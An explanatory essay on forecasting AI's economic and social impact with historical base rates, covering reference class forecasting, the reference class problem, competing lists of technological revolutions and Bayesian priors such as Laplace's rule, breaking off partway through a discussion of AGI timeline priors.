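# Using historical base rates to forecast AI's impact when past technological revolutions are few and unlike one another

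## What a base rate is, and why forecasters turn to past technological revolutions

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind. If 40 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within three years, the base rate of early closure there is 40%. That is a sensible first estimate of the next restaurant's chance of closing early, before considering anything specific to that restaurant. The set of past cases used to calculate the rate, here the 100 restaurants, is called the reference class.

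People who try to forecast what artificial intelligence will do to the economy and society often start by looking for earlier events of the same kind and asking how those turned out. They usually choose technological revolutions, periods in which new techniques changed how most people worked and lived, such as the arrival of steam power, electricity, computers and perhaps farming. Depending on the definition, there have been between two and about two dozen of these revolutions, and they differ greatly from one another. People disagree about how much we can learn about AI from this record. The tools for thinking about that question come from more ordinary problems, such as writing a school textbook and estimating the cost of building roads.

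### The textbook team

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

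He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox had been as hopeful as everyone else, but now he realised that about 40% of the teams he could think of had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it.

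Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called these two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. The inside view is a forecast from the particulars and mechanisms of the case at hand, such as the number of chapters to write and the months each will take. The outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases. The team's inside view was wrong partly because the first chapters were the easy ones, and partly because nobody could have predicted the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that delayed the book. Fox's figures reflected such delays without anyone having to predict their causes, because the earlier teams had presumably run into similar problems.

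The particulars of a case still matter, but they come second, as an adjustment to what Kahneman calls the baseline prediction, the one you should make when you know only the case's category. If you were asked to guess the height of a woman in New York, you should guess the average for women in the city. If you then learned that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, you should guess higher.

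In Kahneman's anecdote, Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this one case a fluke. He argues more generally that a forecaster with a properly chosen reference class at least learns roughly where the answer lies. Choosing that class is easy for textbook teams, but most of the difficulty in forecasting AI's impact starts with that choice.

### Many projects of one kind

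The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into an office procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the method, which he calls reference class forecasting, in three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough that the projects really are comparable with the new one.
2. Collect their outcomes and work out the distribution, for instance what share of them went over budget and by how much.
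3. Place the new project in that distribution and correct its forecast accordingly.

For roads he had data on 172 completed projects. Costs exceeded the estimate by no more than 10% in 40% of them, and by no more than 32% in 80%. So planners who estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million should budget £132 million if they will accept a one-in-five chance of going over, or £115 million if they will accept an even chance. Rail projects need larger corrections, 57% and 40% for the same two levels of risk. Planners can make this calculation without knowing why roads run over budget, and they don't have to judge whether their engineers are better than most unless they have evidence of it.

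Britain adopted the method quickly. In 2003 the Treasury told officials to correct for optimism with data from past projects, and from August 2004 local authorities that wanted money for large transport schemes had to apply Flyvbjerg's corrections. The government's transport guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, requires the size of the correction to be based on an outside view. Denmark followed, and several other governments have used the method on individual projects.

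*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects approved after the change with an older Treasury review of 50 public projects. The average overrun was 38% in the older review and 5% in the later projects. British officials had aimed for half of the later projects to finish within budget, and 62% did. Among 68 American projects budgeted without the method, the target was for 70% to finish within budget, and 53% did.

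These are good numbers, with some qualifications. Park could count only completed projects, which leaves out any that went badly enough to be cancelled, and the older review was not confined to transport. Overruns also fell partly because a bigger budget is harder to exceed. This is not a flaw in a method meant to produce honest budgets, but it means the roads did not necessarily become cheaper to build. The spread of results is more relevant here. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so a good reference class got the average about right but left the outcome of any single project very uncertain.

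*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable results for the method, with some exceptions. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement in estimates, and the method added little in Iceland, where road estimates were already fairly accurate. The review also describes a trade-off that is important for AI. A class as wide as "road projects" provides plenty of data, but the projects differ widely. Each extra requirement, such as the same size, terrain or kind of contract, makes the remaining projects more alike but leaves fewer of them. Rare projects such as nuclear power plants may never provide enough cases for statistics. There are no fusion power plants to use as cases, so one group of engineers has proposed using non-fusion projects of similar novelty and complexity.

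Flyvbjerg acknowledged in 2006 that the right reference class is harder to find when the technology is new and unfamiliar, and that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes without any precedent. These problems are minor for road builders, but both are serious concerns for anyone forecasting the effects of AI.

### Comparison classes in a forecasting tournament

Roads are repetitive, so base rates might help with them but not with one-off events. The best evidence on one-off events comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The project named the top 2% of its forecasters each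 year "superforecasters".

In an experiment within the tournament, the project randomly assigned some volunteers to receive only about an hour of training. They learned to use comparison classes (the project's name for reference classes), average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. The project measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones by modest margins in all four years. The margin was 10% in the first year (an average score of 0.38 against 0.42), 12% in the second, and 6% and 7% in the last two.

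The improvement from training may not all be due to base rates. In the first year, the project also tested a different module, which taught people to think through scenarios, assumptions and causes. That module improved scores by 11%, as much as the one that included comparison classes. The experiment therefore showed that training helps, but not which part of the training is responsible.

The evidence that comparison classes in particular improve forecasts is correlational. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle lay behind each of their explanations. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better accuracy. Comparison classes may have improved the forecasts, or the people who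 ticked that box may have been better forecasters anyway.

Tetlock's advice, which Kokotajlo passes on, is to start with the outside view and then adjust with the inside view, as in the example of the tall basketball player's mother. Kokotajlo also warns that the tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics and typically looked between a month and a year ahead. They don't directly test how well base rates work for questions about advanced AI over decades. He still concludes that people should use the outside view far more than comes naturally to them, because he thinks the habits of good forecasters look like general skills rather than tricks for one subject.

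### How far to adjust

"Start from the base rate and adjust" leaves open how far. Probability theory has an exact answer, for anyone who can supply the numbers. The probability held before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the probability held afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the three:

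posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 60% is odds of 3 to 2.

A textbook team that accepts Fox's figures has a prior probability of finishing of 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. Then the ministry official who championed the book resigns. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the teams that finished had lost their official at this stage, as had 60% of the teams that gave up. The likelihood ratio for finishing is 20/60, or one third. The posterior odds are 3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is a probability of one in three. Counting teams gives the same answer. Of 100 such teams, 60 finish, including 12 that lost their official, and 40 give up, including 24 that lost theirs. So 12 of the 36 teams that lost their official finish.

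The rule also helps explain what misled Kahneman's colleagues. They had an outline and two chapters, and felt they were making progress, but the teams that later gave up had reached a comparable stage. Evidence that appears about as often before failure as before success has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so multiplying the prior odds by it barely changes them.

The forecast also depends on the prior. A colleague might think the right comparison is with professional textbook publishers, who finish 90% of what they start (another invented figure). The colleague's prior odds are then 9 to 1. After the same resignation and with the same likelihood ratio, they fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, compared with the first forecaster's 33%. The two agree about the evidence and the arithmetic and differ only in their choice of reference class. Much stronger evidence would bring their forecasts closer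 together. With a likelihood ratio of 1/100, both would put the chance of finishing below 10%.

Some project forecasters already work like this. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a method that takes its prior from the reference class, then updates it with a model of the particular project. In simulated cases, the combined forecast had a smaller error than either the reference class or the model alone.

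### From roads to revolutions

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. Many people expect AI to become one, and if it does, the earlier ones look like its natural reference class.

Someone who says "AI will be like electricity" is making a base-rate claim, even without giving a number. They are placing AI in the class of general-purpose technologies and expecting it to turn out as those did, which typically means spreading slowly through an economy that keeps growing at about its usual pace. Someone who says "AI will be like the Industrial Revolution" is also making a base-rate claim, but their class is the rare changes after which the whole economy grew at a different pace, so their forecast is far more dramatic. The two may agree on every fact about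 present AI systems and still make very different forecasts.

For road projects, more data could narrow this kind of disagreement. When Flyvbjerg and two colleagues studied Hong Kong's roadworks, they compared 25 local projects with a benchmark of 863 similar ones, enough to check whether Hong Kong's projects turned out like those elsewhere. A forecaster who compares AI with the Industrial Revolution has one earlier case, or two if the start of farming belongs in the same class, and those two are thousands of years apart.

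## Which past changes count as cases

Whether farming and the Industrial Revolution belong in the same class depends on which similarities matter for a forecast about AI, and more data would not settle that. Philosophers have known about the general problem for more than 150 years.

### The reference class problem

Any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. These classes can have different base rates, and the data don't settle which to use. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty, now called the reference class problem, in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures could be true, yet a doctor deciding whether to send a consumptive Englishman there would put his chance of benefiting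 at no more than 10% if he counts as an Englishman and at 90% if he counts as a consumptive.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, later proposed in *The Theory of Probability* using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. In Venn's example, that would be consumptive English people, if anyone had kept records of how they did in Madeira. Without such records, Reichenbach's rule would not help the doctor choose between the two wider classes, since neither contains the other.

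Forecasters can also narrow a reference class until it contains only the case they want to forecast. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un is likely to live. Men in North Korea have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his brother died at 46. Perhaps the lifespans of dictators are more relevant, or those of dictators of small countries, or those of dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and was killed by rebels, but that last class has only one member.

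The reference class problem is obvious for philosophers who define a probability as a frequency within a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability face versions of it, including the subjectivist account, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster can say that 30% is how confident they are, but they still need a reason for saying 30% and not 3%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief.

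*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the problem is easier for people who make many predictions at once. If an insurer has two models that disagree about thousands of customers, it can wait and see which does worse. The problem remains for single cases such as AI.

### Seven lists of revolutions

Writers on technology have drawn up several lists that could serve as AI's reference class. The shortest contains only the changes after which the world economy grew at a different pace. Popular histories count three industrial revolutions, often with a fourth now under way. The economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771 in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of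 plants to nanotechnology. They note in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that some of their colleagues accept only two or three. Makrehchi (2025) gives two more lists in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*.

| List | What qualifies | Count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions of the whole economy | World growth settles at a different pace | 2 (farming, industry), or 3 with the emergence of humans | Writing, printing, electricity, computers |
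| Industrial revolutions | A new way of powering or organising industry | 3 (steam; electricity and mass production; computers), or 4 with the present one | Everything before the 18th century |
| Perez's revolutions | A cluster of new technologies and industries that brings an investment boom and then spreads through the economy | 5 | Everything before 1771 |
| General-purpose technologies, narrow list | An extreme case of radical innovation since the Industrial Revolution | 2 (steam, electricity), or 3 with computing and communications | Railways, cars, the printing press |
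| General-purpose technologies, broad list | Wide use across the economy, continuing improvement, many further inventions | 24 | Widely useful principles such as mechanics; important inventions with a narrow use, such as the cotton gin |
| Makrehchi's recent revolutions | Automates a human task and opens it to most people | 4 (personal computers, the internet, mobile networks, AI) | Everything before the 1970s |
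| Makrehchi's upheavals | Comes closest to a complete break in history | 7, including writing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons | Farming, electricity |

Two of these counts, the four industrial revolutions and Makrehchi's four recent ones, include AI itself. AI cannot be a past case in a forecast about AI, so each count has three usable cases.

The short lists are not just the biggest items from the long ones. In a review of the 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) reports its claim that steam was the only general-purpose technology of the years 1760 to 1830 and a fairly minor factor in the Industrial Revolution. If that is right, the Industrial Revolution was not caused by a single technology, and a forecaster who moves from "AI is the new steam engine" to "AI will bring a new Industrial Revolution" has switched reference classes.

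The broad list has the most careful criteria. Bekar and colleagues require a general-purpose technology to have six characteristics:

1. It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers and chips did.
2. It makes many later inventions possible.
3. Some of those inventions change society, politics and the structure of the economy.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has applications across much or all of the economy.
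6. It starts out crude and improves over a long period.

These criteria rule out some odd candidates, such as the felt-tipped pen, which the historian Alexander Field had suggested as a "general-purpose" innovation of little importance. Bekar and colleagues answer that it fails because other pens can replace it. They admit that the boundary is a matter of degree. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but exactly when is open to argument. Mokyr is puzzled that the list includes ships, because they can carry almost anything, but leaves out the screw, which is part of almost every machine.

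Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave the size of the economic effect out of their six characteristics. Lasers qualify because people use them in many places, from hospitals to shops, even though they fitted into the existing economy without causing great disruption. Other economists include a large effect in the definition. Their definition can't be used to estimate a base rate, because if a technology must have a large and lasting effect on the economy to join the class, then 100% of the class will have had one. Under Bekar and colleagues' definition, a historian could at least count the share of general-purpose technologies that had large effects.

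Field also doubted whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to justify a common category. Bekar and colleagues reply that every category ignores some differences, and that this one has proved useful in models of economic growth. That is a fair defence of the category as a tool for theorists, but a forecaster also needs what happened with some technologies in the category to be a guide to what will happen with the next.

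### How high to set the bar

People who agree about the kind of event to count still have to decide how big it must be. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and looked for events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% of humanity lowers the rate to about 0.2% a year. Someone who quotes "the base rate of global catastrophe" could mean either figure.

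The 0.2% figure relies on Steinhardt's finding that, above the 1% threshold, an event ten times as deadly is roughly ten times as rare. This pattern doesn't hold below 1%, since lowering the threshold to 0.1% of humanity raises the yearly rate only fourfold, to 8%. The estimated rate also depends on the starting date, because recorded catastrophes of every kind become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This is true even of famines, which better farming should have made rarer, so Steinhardt suspects that many earlier disasters are missing from the records.

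The bar has an even larger effect on technological revolutions. Suppose someone wants the chance that a new one begins in a given decade:

- Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 24 technologies are spread over the roughly 11,000 years since farming began, or one every 460 years. That gives about 2% per decade.
- The two transitions of the whole economy, over the same period, give about 0.2%.
- Perez's five revolutions began between 1771 and 1971, on average 50 years apart, which gives 20%.

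The highest of these figures is about a hundred times the lowest. They are crude because they are based on the assumption that revolutions arrive at a steady pace, even though more than half of the 24 technologies date from after 1750. A forecaster could count only the modern period, but that would be another choice of reference class.

### Successes and failures

The past cases a forecaster needs depend on the question. A forecast of whether AI will be a revolution should draw on all the technologies that people once expected to be revolutionary, including those that disappointed them. If the forecaster instead assumes that AI will be a revolution and asks what would follow, only the technologies that succeeded are relevant.

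The lists in the table contain almost nothing but successes. Using them to estimate whether AI will succeed is like estimating a new restaurant's chance of survival from a guide to the oldest restaurants in town. The guide would list only survivors whether the town's failure rate was 10% or 90%.

A list of only the technologies that transformed the economy can help estimate how long a transformation takes, but not how likely it is. Suppose people expected 100 technologies to transform the economy, 20 did, and 18 of those 20 took more than 30 years. A historian who knows only about the 20 can reasonably conclude that if AI transforms the economy, it will probably take more than 30 years. But the historian can't work out that the success rate was 20%, because the list would be the same if there had been 1,000 candidates.

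The failures are hard to collect. Bekar and colleagues mention one, the hydrogen fuel cell, which has many characteristics of a potential general-purpose technology but which engineers have not made efficient enough for use across the economy. Supersonic passenger flight might be another. There must be many more that few people remember, because historians have less reason to write about a technology that changed nothing.

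People already have high expectations for AI. If the question is how often such expectations come true, the relevant cases are technologies that people had high expectations for at the time. That excludes some of the largest successes too. Bekar and colleagues say that the computer and the internet came as a surprise, since their inventors had built them for specific uses.

### An attempt at the full calculation

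Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to include inventions that fell short of their promise. He was studying superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a very wide range of tasks, and he calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise. He went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story about how they would fundamentally change the world. He merged versions of the same invention, then counted how many had changed the world on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution.

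He combined these counts with a standard starting assumption, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary invention to the record, half a success and half a failure, which keeps the estimate from being exactly 0% or 100% when there are few cases. The estimated chance of being transformative was 17.8% for inventions that looked potentially transformative beforehand and 1.25% for historic inventions in general. The estimate for AI is therefore about fourteen times higher if AI is classed with inventions that looked transformative than if it is classed with inventions in general.

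AI looks transformative to many people, so the higher figure seems more relevant, but it may be too high as a base rate. Wikipedia's timeline includes only inventions of some importance, so many flops are missing. Freitas-Groff also knew which inventions had been transformative when he judged which would have looked transformative, and it is easier to imagine why the printing press would have looked that way than something now forgotten. He thought the estimates were about right for superhuman AI, or perhaps slightly low, because they leave out other evidence about AI.

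He also estimated the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070. His classes included:

- **Known threats of human extinction**, such as asteroids and engineered diseases. The average risk over 50 years was about 0.005%.
- **Earlier inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction.** The average was about 4%. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so this figure comes entirely from the prior and from the number of inventions he judged threatening. He suggests treating it as an upper limit.
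- **The arrival of a much more capable species**, judged by what happened to other species. The average was about 7%.

He also looked at AI systems to date and defective products. The probability of extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and interpreted the reference classes.

A similar spread appears within a single class. Freitas-Groff took a figure of 50% for the share of large-animal species, such as mammoths and giant sloths, that died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case of a newly intelligent species, the base rate is 50%. Averaged over the eight species of great ape, it is 6.25%, because as far as he knows the other seven have caused no extinctions. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. All three calculations use the same extinction evidence and differ only in which animals count as cases of "a newly intelligent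 species".

### Reference class tennis

When two people disagree about AI, each can usually find a reference class that supports their own view. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, calls this "reference class tennis". Each side insists that its class is the right one, and neither has a way to prove it.

Manheim imagined which reference classes two well-known opponents would choose to forecast AI's impact over the following decade. He thought the economist Robin Hanson would pick supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, might pick the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent progress of computers. Hanson's imagined class suggests a modest forecast, while Yudkowsky's suggests a dramatic one. Whether a technology belongs in a class can also change. Investors have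 put enormous sums into AI since 2020, so it no longer fits the class Manheim attributed to Hanson.

Yudkowsky, whom Muehlhauser quotes, concludes that the outside view works well for problems that share their causes with many earlier ones, such as writing a textbook, but fails for things that are truly new. For those, he recommends thinking through the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions. He also complains that people who rely on a single reference class make forecasts far more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. His example is a prediction, based on the earlier growth modes (long periods of roughly constant growth), that in the next mode the economy will take between a month and a year to double in size.

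Hanson answers that inventing a new theory for an unfamiliar situation is much too easy. He would rather rely on categories that have already proved useful to a large community of researchers working on related problems. This is a reason to prefer a class like "general-purpose technology", which has a research literature behind it, to an ad hoc one like "things that looked a bit like AI". But researchers developed the category of general-purpose technology to explain economic growth, and its success there is weak evidence that it will predict the effects of a machine that can do intellectual work.

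### Combining several classes

Muehlhauser proposes that people use several reference classes instead of looking for the one right class, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust the result for anything they know about the particular case. Someone choosing a restaurant in San Francisco does this without thinking about it, by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. Muehlhauser would also replace the phrase "the outside view" with "an outside view". Manheim similarly recommends that "foxes consult many hedgehogs", using a distinction popular among forecasters between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small ones.

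Using several classes protects a forecaster from relying entirely on one bad comparison, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each class. *Combining Forecasts* works through an example about whether a book will stay in the top three of a bestseller list. The closest comparisons include a class with only two books, while the class with the most data is the least like the book in question. The suggested solution is to give each class a score out of ten for its quantity of data and its similarity to the case, and to use the scores as weights. These scores are guesses. A forecaster who does this every week soon finds out whether they were good, but the weights for AI can't be tested this way because there is no series of past AI revolutions.

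Freitas-Groff gives two figures for transformative inventions, 1.25% based on inventions in general and 17.8% based on inventions that looked transformative. Their average depends heavily on how they are weighted. Equal weights give 9.5%, putting 90% of the weight on inventions in general gives 2.9%, and putting 90% on inventions that looked transformative gives 16.1%. Freitas-Groff reports an average of 13.7%, which corresponds to weights of about three to one in favour of the inventions that looked transformative. A reader who sees only the 13.7% might take it for a finding about history, when it depends largely on a judgment about the weights.

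Averaging these two figures is questionable, because inventions that looked transformative are a subset of inventions in general, and AI is in the subset. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrower class if its record is reliable, just as a doctor with good figures for English people with tuberculosis has no reason to add figures for all English people. Averaging makes more sense for classes that merely overlap, although it can count the same history twice. Electricity, for instance, is in both Perez's list and the list of 24. Freitas-Groff gives less weight to classes that largely repeat one another, which helps, but he has to judge how much less.

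The estimate also depends on the kind of average used. The arithmetic average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, while their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 1%. Large numbers dominate an arithmetic average, and very small ones pull a geometric average down sharply. When Freitas-Groff averaged across his reference classes for human extinction by 2070, the arithmetic method gave 3.75% and the geometric method 0.03%, more than a hundredfold difference.

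He accepts that reference class tennis happens but does not think it is a damning objection. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of answers suggests what range is reasonable, and the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his own results, worry about extinction rises with the weight given to what humans did to other animals. The method seems most useful for showing two people that they disagree about whether AI is more like a new species or a new machine, which they can then discuss, though it won't tell them who is right.

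In the comments on Manheim's post, one reader thought it did not explain how to choose between outside views, and offered $100 to anyone who could solve that problem. Another thought the main problem was how to weight the reference classes, but pointed out that the number of possible classes has no clear limit and that the few a forecaster thinks of are a biased sample. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but not the right answer. In Manheim's view, a forecaster needs a model of how the thing being forecast works, because the model determines what to count. For example, someone who models a share price as a random walk would look at how much the prices of similar companies move, rather than at the prices themselves.

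Forecasters who take an outside view of AI must first choose which past changes to compare it with, and that choice depends on their inside view of what AI is. Someone who thinks of it as a tool that firms must reorganise themselves to use will look up how long firms took to reorganise around electricity. Someone who thinks of it as a growing supply of researchers will look for times when the number of people producing new ideas rose sharply.

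## What two, five or twenty-four cases can tell

Suppose a forecaster has settled on one list of past revolutions and each one is an equally good guide to AI. The second assumption is false, but it helps show how much of the difficulty comes just from having so few cases.

People who worry about AI and jobs often hear that no technological revolution has caused lasting mass unemployment. If this is true of every revolution on the forecaster's list, what is the chance that the next one will be different?

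None of the three past revolutions had this outcome, so the simplest estimate of its probability is zero, but three cases can't justify certainty about a fourth. A traveller who has spent three dry days in an unfamiliar country doesn't conclude that it never rains there, because she arrived with some idea of how often it rains in most places. The three dry days change that idea a little, and statisticians have a standard way of working out how much.

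### Adding imaginary revolutions to the real ones

Call *p* the chance that any one revolution causes lasting mass unemployment. Nobody knows *p*, so the forecaster spreads probability over all its possible values, from 0 to 1. A convenient way to do this is with a Beta distribution, a curve whose height at each value of *p* is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

The forecaster chooses the numbers *a* and *b*. The average value of *p* under this curve is a/(a + b), which is the forecaster's estimate before looking at the record.

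Now suppose the outcome occurred in *k* of *n* past revolutions. For any given *p*, the probability of that record is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), with one factor of *p* for each revolution that had the outcome and one factor of 1−*p* for each that didn't. Bayes' rule tells the forecaster to multiply the prior by this, which gives

p^(a+k−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−k−1)

This is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of *a* and b + n − k in place of *b*. Its average is

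(a + k) / (a + b + n)

and this is the probability that the next revolution will have the outcome. The forecaster has in effect added *a* imaginary revolutions with mass unemployment and *b* without it to the real ones, and then worked out the share. The total, a + b, is the number of virtual observations, and it measures how firmly the forecaster holds the prior. Two people may both start at 50%, one with two virtual observations and the other with two thousand. After a single revolution without mass unemployment, the first person's estimate drops to 33% and the second person's to 49.98%.

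The formula is also an average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency, weighted by a + b and *n* respectively. Three real revolutions therefore get 60% of the weight if the prior counts as two virtual observations, but 3% if it counts as a hundred.

### Two ways to start with no opinion

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated every value of *p* as equally likely at the start, which means setting *a* and *b* both to 1. The estimate is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. After eight sunrises in a row, the estimated chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow is 1/10.

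Treating every value of *p* as equally likely is neutral only on that scale. *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* points out that a person could just as well treat all values of the odds as equally likely. The first assumption gives a 50% chance that *p* is above one half, and so a 50% chance that mass unemployment comes on average at least once every two revolutions, which someone with no idea how rare the outcome is would hardly claim.

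The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. For this problem it sets *a* and *b* both to one half, so it counts as one virtual observation, compared with two for Laplace's prior. It also puts more probability near 0 and 1, giving about a 20% chance that *p* is below one in ten, compared with 10% under Laplace's. This suits outcomes that either almost always happen or almost never do. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior for his counts of inventions.

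Here are the estimates for an outcome that has never occurred:

| Past revolutions, none with the outcome | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 78% |
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |
| 5 | 14% | 8% | 45% |
| 24 | 4% | 2% | 12% |

The upper bound in the last column needs no prior. It is the value of *p* at which *n* cases in a row would have only a 5% chance of avoiding the outcome, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For three revolutions, solving (1−p)^3 = 0.05 gives about 63%. If each revolution had a 63% chance of causing mass unemployment, three in a row would still avoid it about 5% of the time. Three cases therefore rule out very little, but the bound is not an estimate and gives no reason to believe the true chance is 63%.

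Suppose that some kind of failure had never occurred on any of Flyvbjerg's 172 roads. Laplace's rule would put the chance for the next road at 0.6%, and the upper bound would be 1.7%. A road planner could reasonably be reassured that it has never happened, but the same observation about three technological revolutions is much weaker evidence.

### How weak "it has never happened" is

Likelihood ratios show the same thing without requiring a prior. Suppose one economist thinks that 30% of technological revolutions cause lasting mass unemployment, and another thinks that 1% do. The probability of three revolutions without it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, if the first economist is right, and 97% if the second is. The record therefore favours the second economist by less than 3 to 1. That is evidence, but too weak to persuade anyone who had good reasons for the 30% figure. With 24 revolutions and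 no lasting mass unemployment, the ratio would be about 4,000 to 1, and the first economist would have to abandon that figure.

Even 24 cases don't separate small probabilities well. If the first economist had said 10%, a record of 24 revolutions without mass unemployment would favour the second by only about 10 to 1. The difference between a 10% chance and a 1% chance matters when the outcome is as serious as a lasting loss of work for much of the population.

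More cases without the outcome also don't settle which prior was right. Both estimates in the table fall as *n* grows, but the ratio between them rises from 1.6 with three cases to 1.9 with 24, and approaches 2 as more are added. A more sceptical forecaster, whose prior is one imaginary revolution with mass unemployment and 99 without it, starts at 1%. This forecaster's estimate falls to 0.97% after three real revolutions without mass unemployment, and to 0.81% after 24. Laplace's rule gives 20% after the same three revolutions.

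In a short record, one judgment about one case can also change the answer a lot. Suppose a historian argues that one of the three revolutions did cause mass unemployment lasting at least a generation. If the forecaster agrees, Laplace's estimate rises from 20% to 40%. In a list of 24, the same change would raise it only from 4% to 8%.

None of this favours pessimists. "No revolution has caused lasting mass unemployment" and "employment has always recovered" describe the same record, so Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance of recovery after three out of three cases. A forecaster who expects AI to transform world economic growth because farming and industry both did has only two cases. Both were listed because they transformed growth, and the rule gives 75% for two out of two.

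### The chance that the next revolution is the largest yet

Forecasters often want to know how large an effect will be. A few past cases are enough to give a definite answer to one version of this question. The only assumption needed is exchangeability, which means that relabelling or reordering the cases wouldn't change what we expect of the next one.

If the past revolutions and the next one are exchangeable, and no two raise output per person by the same amount, each is equally likely to raise it the most. With *n* past revolutions, the chance that the next is the largest yet is therefore 1/(n + 1). That is one in three with two past cases, one in four with three, one in six with five, and one in 25 with 24. Similarly, if people enter a room in random order, the fourth to arrive has a one-in-four chance of being the tallest so far, whatever the spread of heights.

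By the same reasoning, the chance that the next revolution is the smallest yet is also 1/(n + 1). After three revolutions, there is an even chance that the fourth will fall outside the range of the first three. With 24 past cases, the chance of falling outside the range is only 8%. The range of a handful of cases is therefore not a limit, and we can't be sure from it that AI's effect will lie between that of computers and that of steam.

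The rule gives no information about how much larger a record-breaking revolution would be. It also fails if revolutions have been getting larger over time, because the next one is then more likely than any earlier one to be the largest.

### Sixty-four years without success

A forecaster can count years of effort instead of revolutions, which helps with the different question of when a technology that nobody has ever built will arrive. In a detailed 2021 attempt, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

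Davidson deliberately ignored almost everything known about AI. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people consider the start of AI research. Each year this person learned only how many researchers were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether anyone had built AGI. Davidson asked what this person should think about AGI in 2021.

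He began with Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial that could have produced AGI. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI over the 16 years to 2036.

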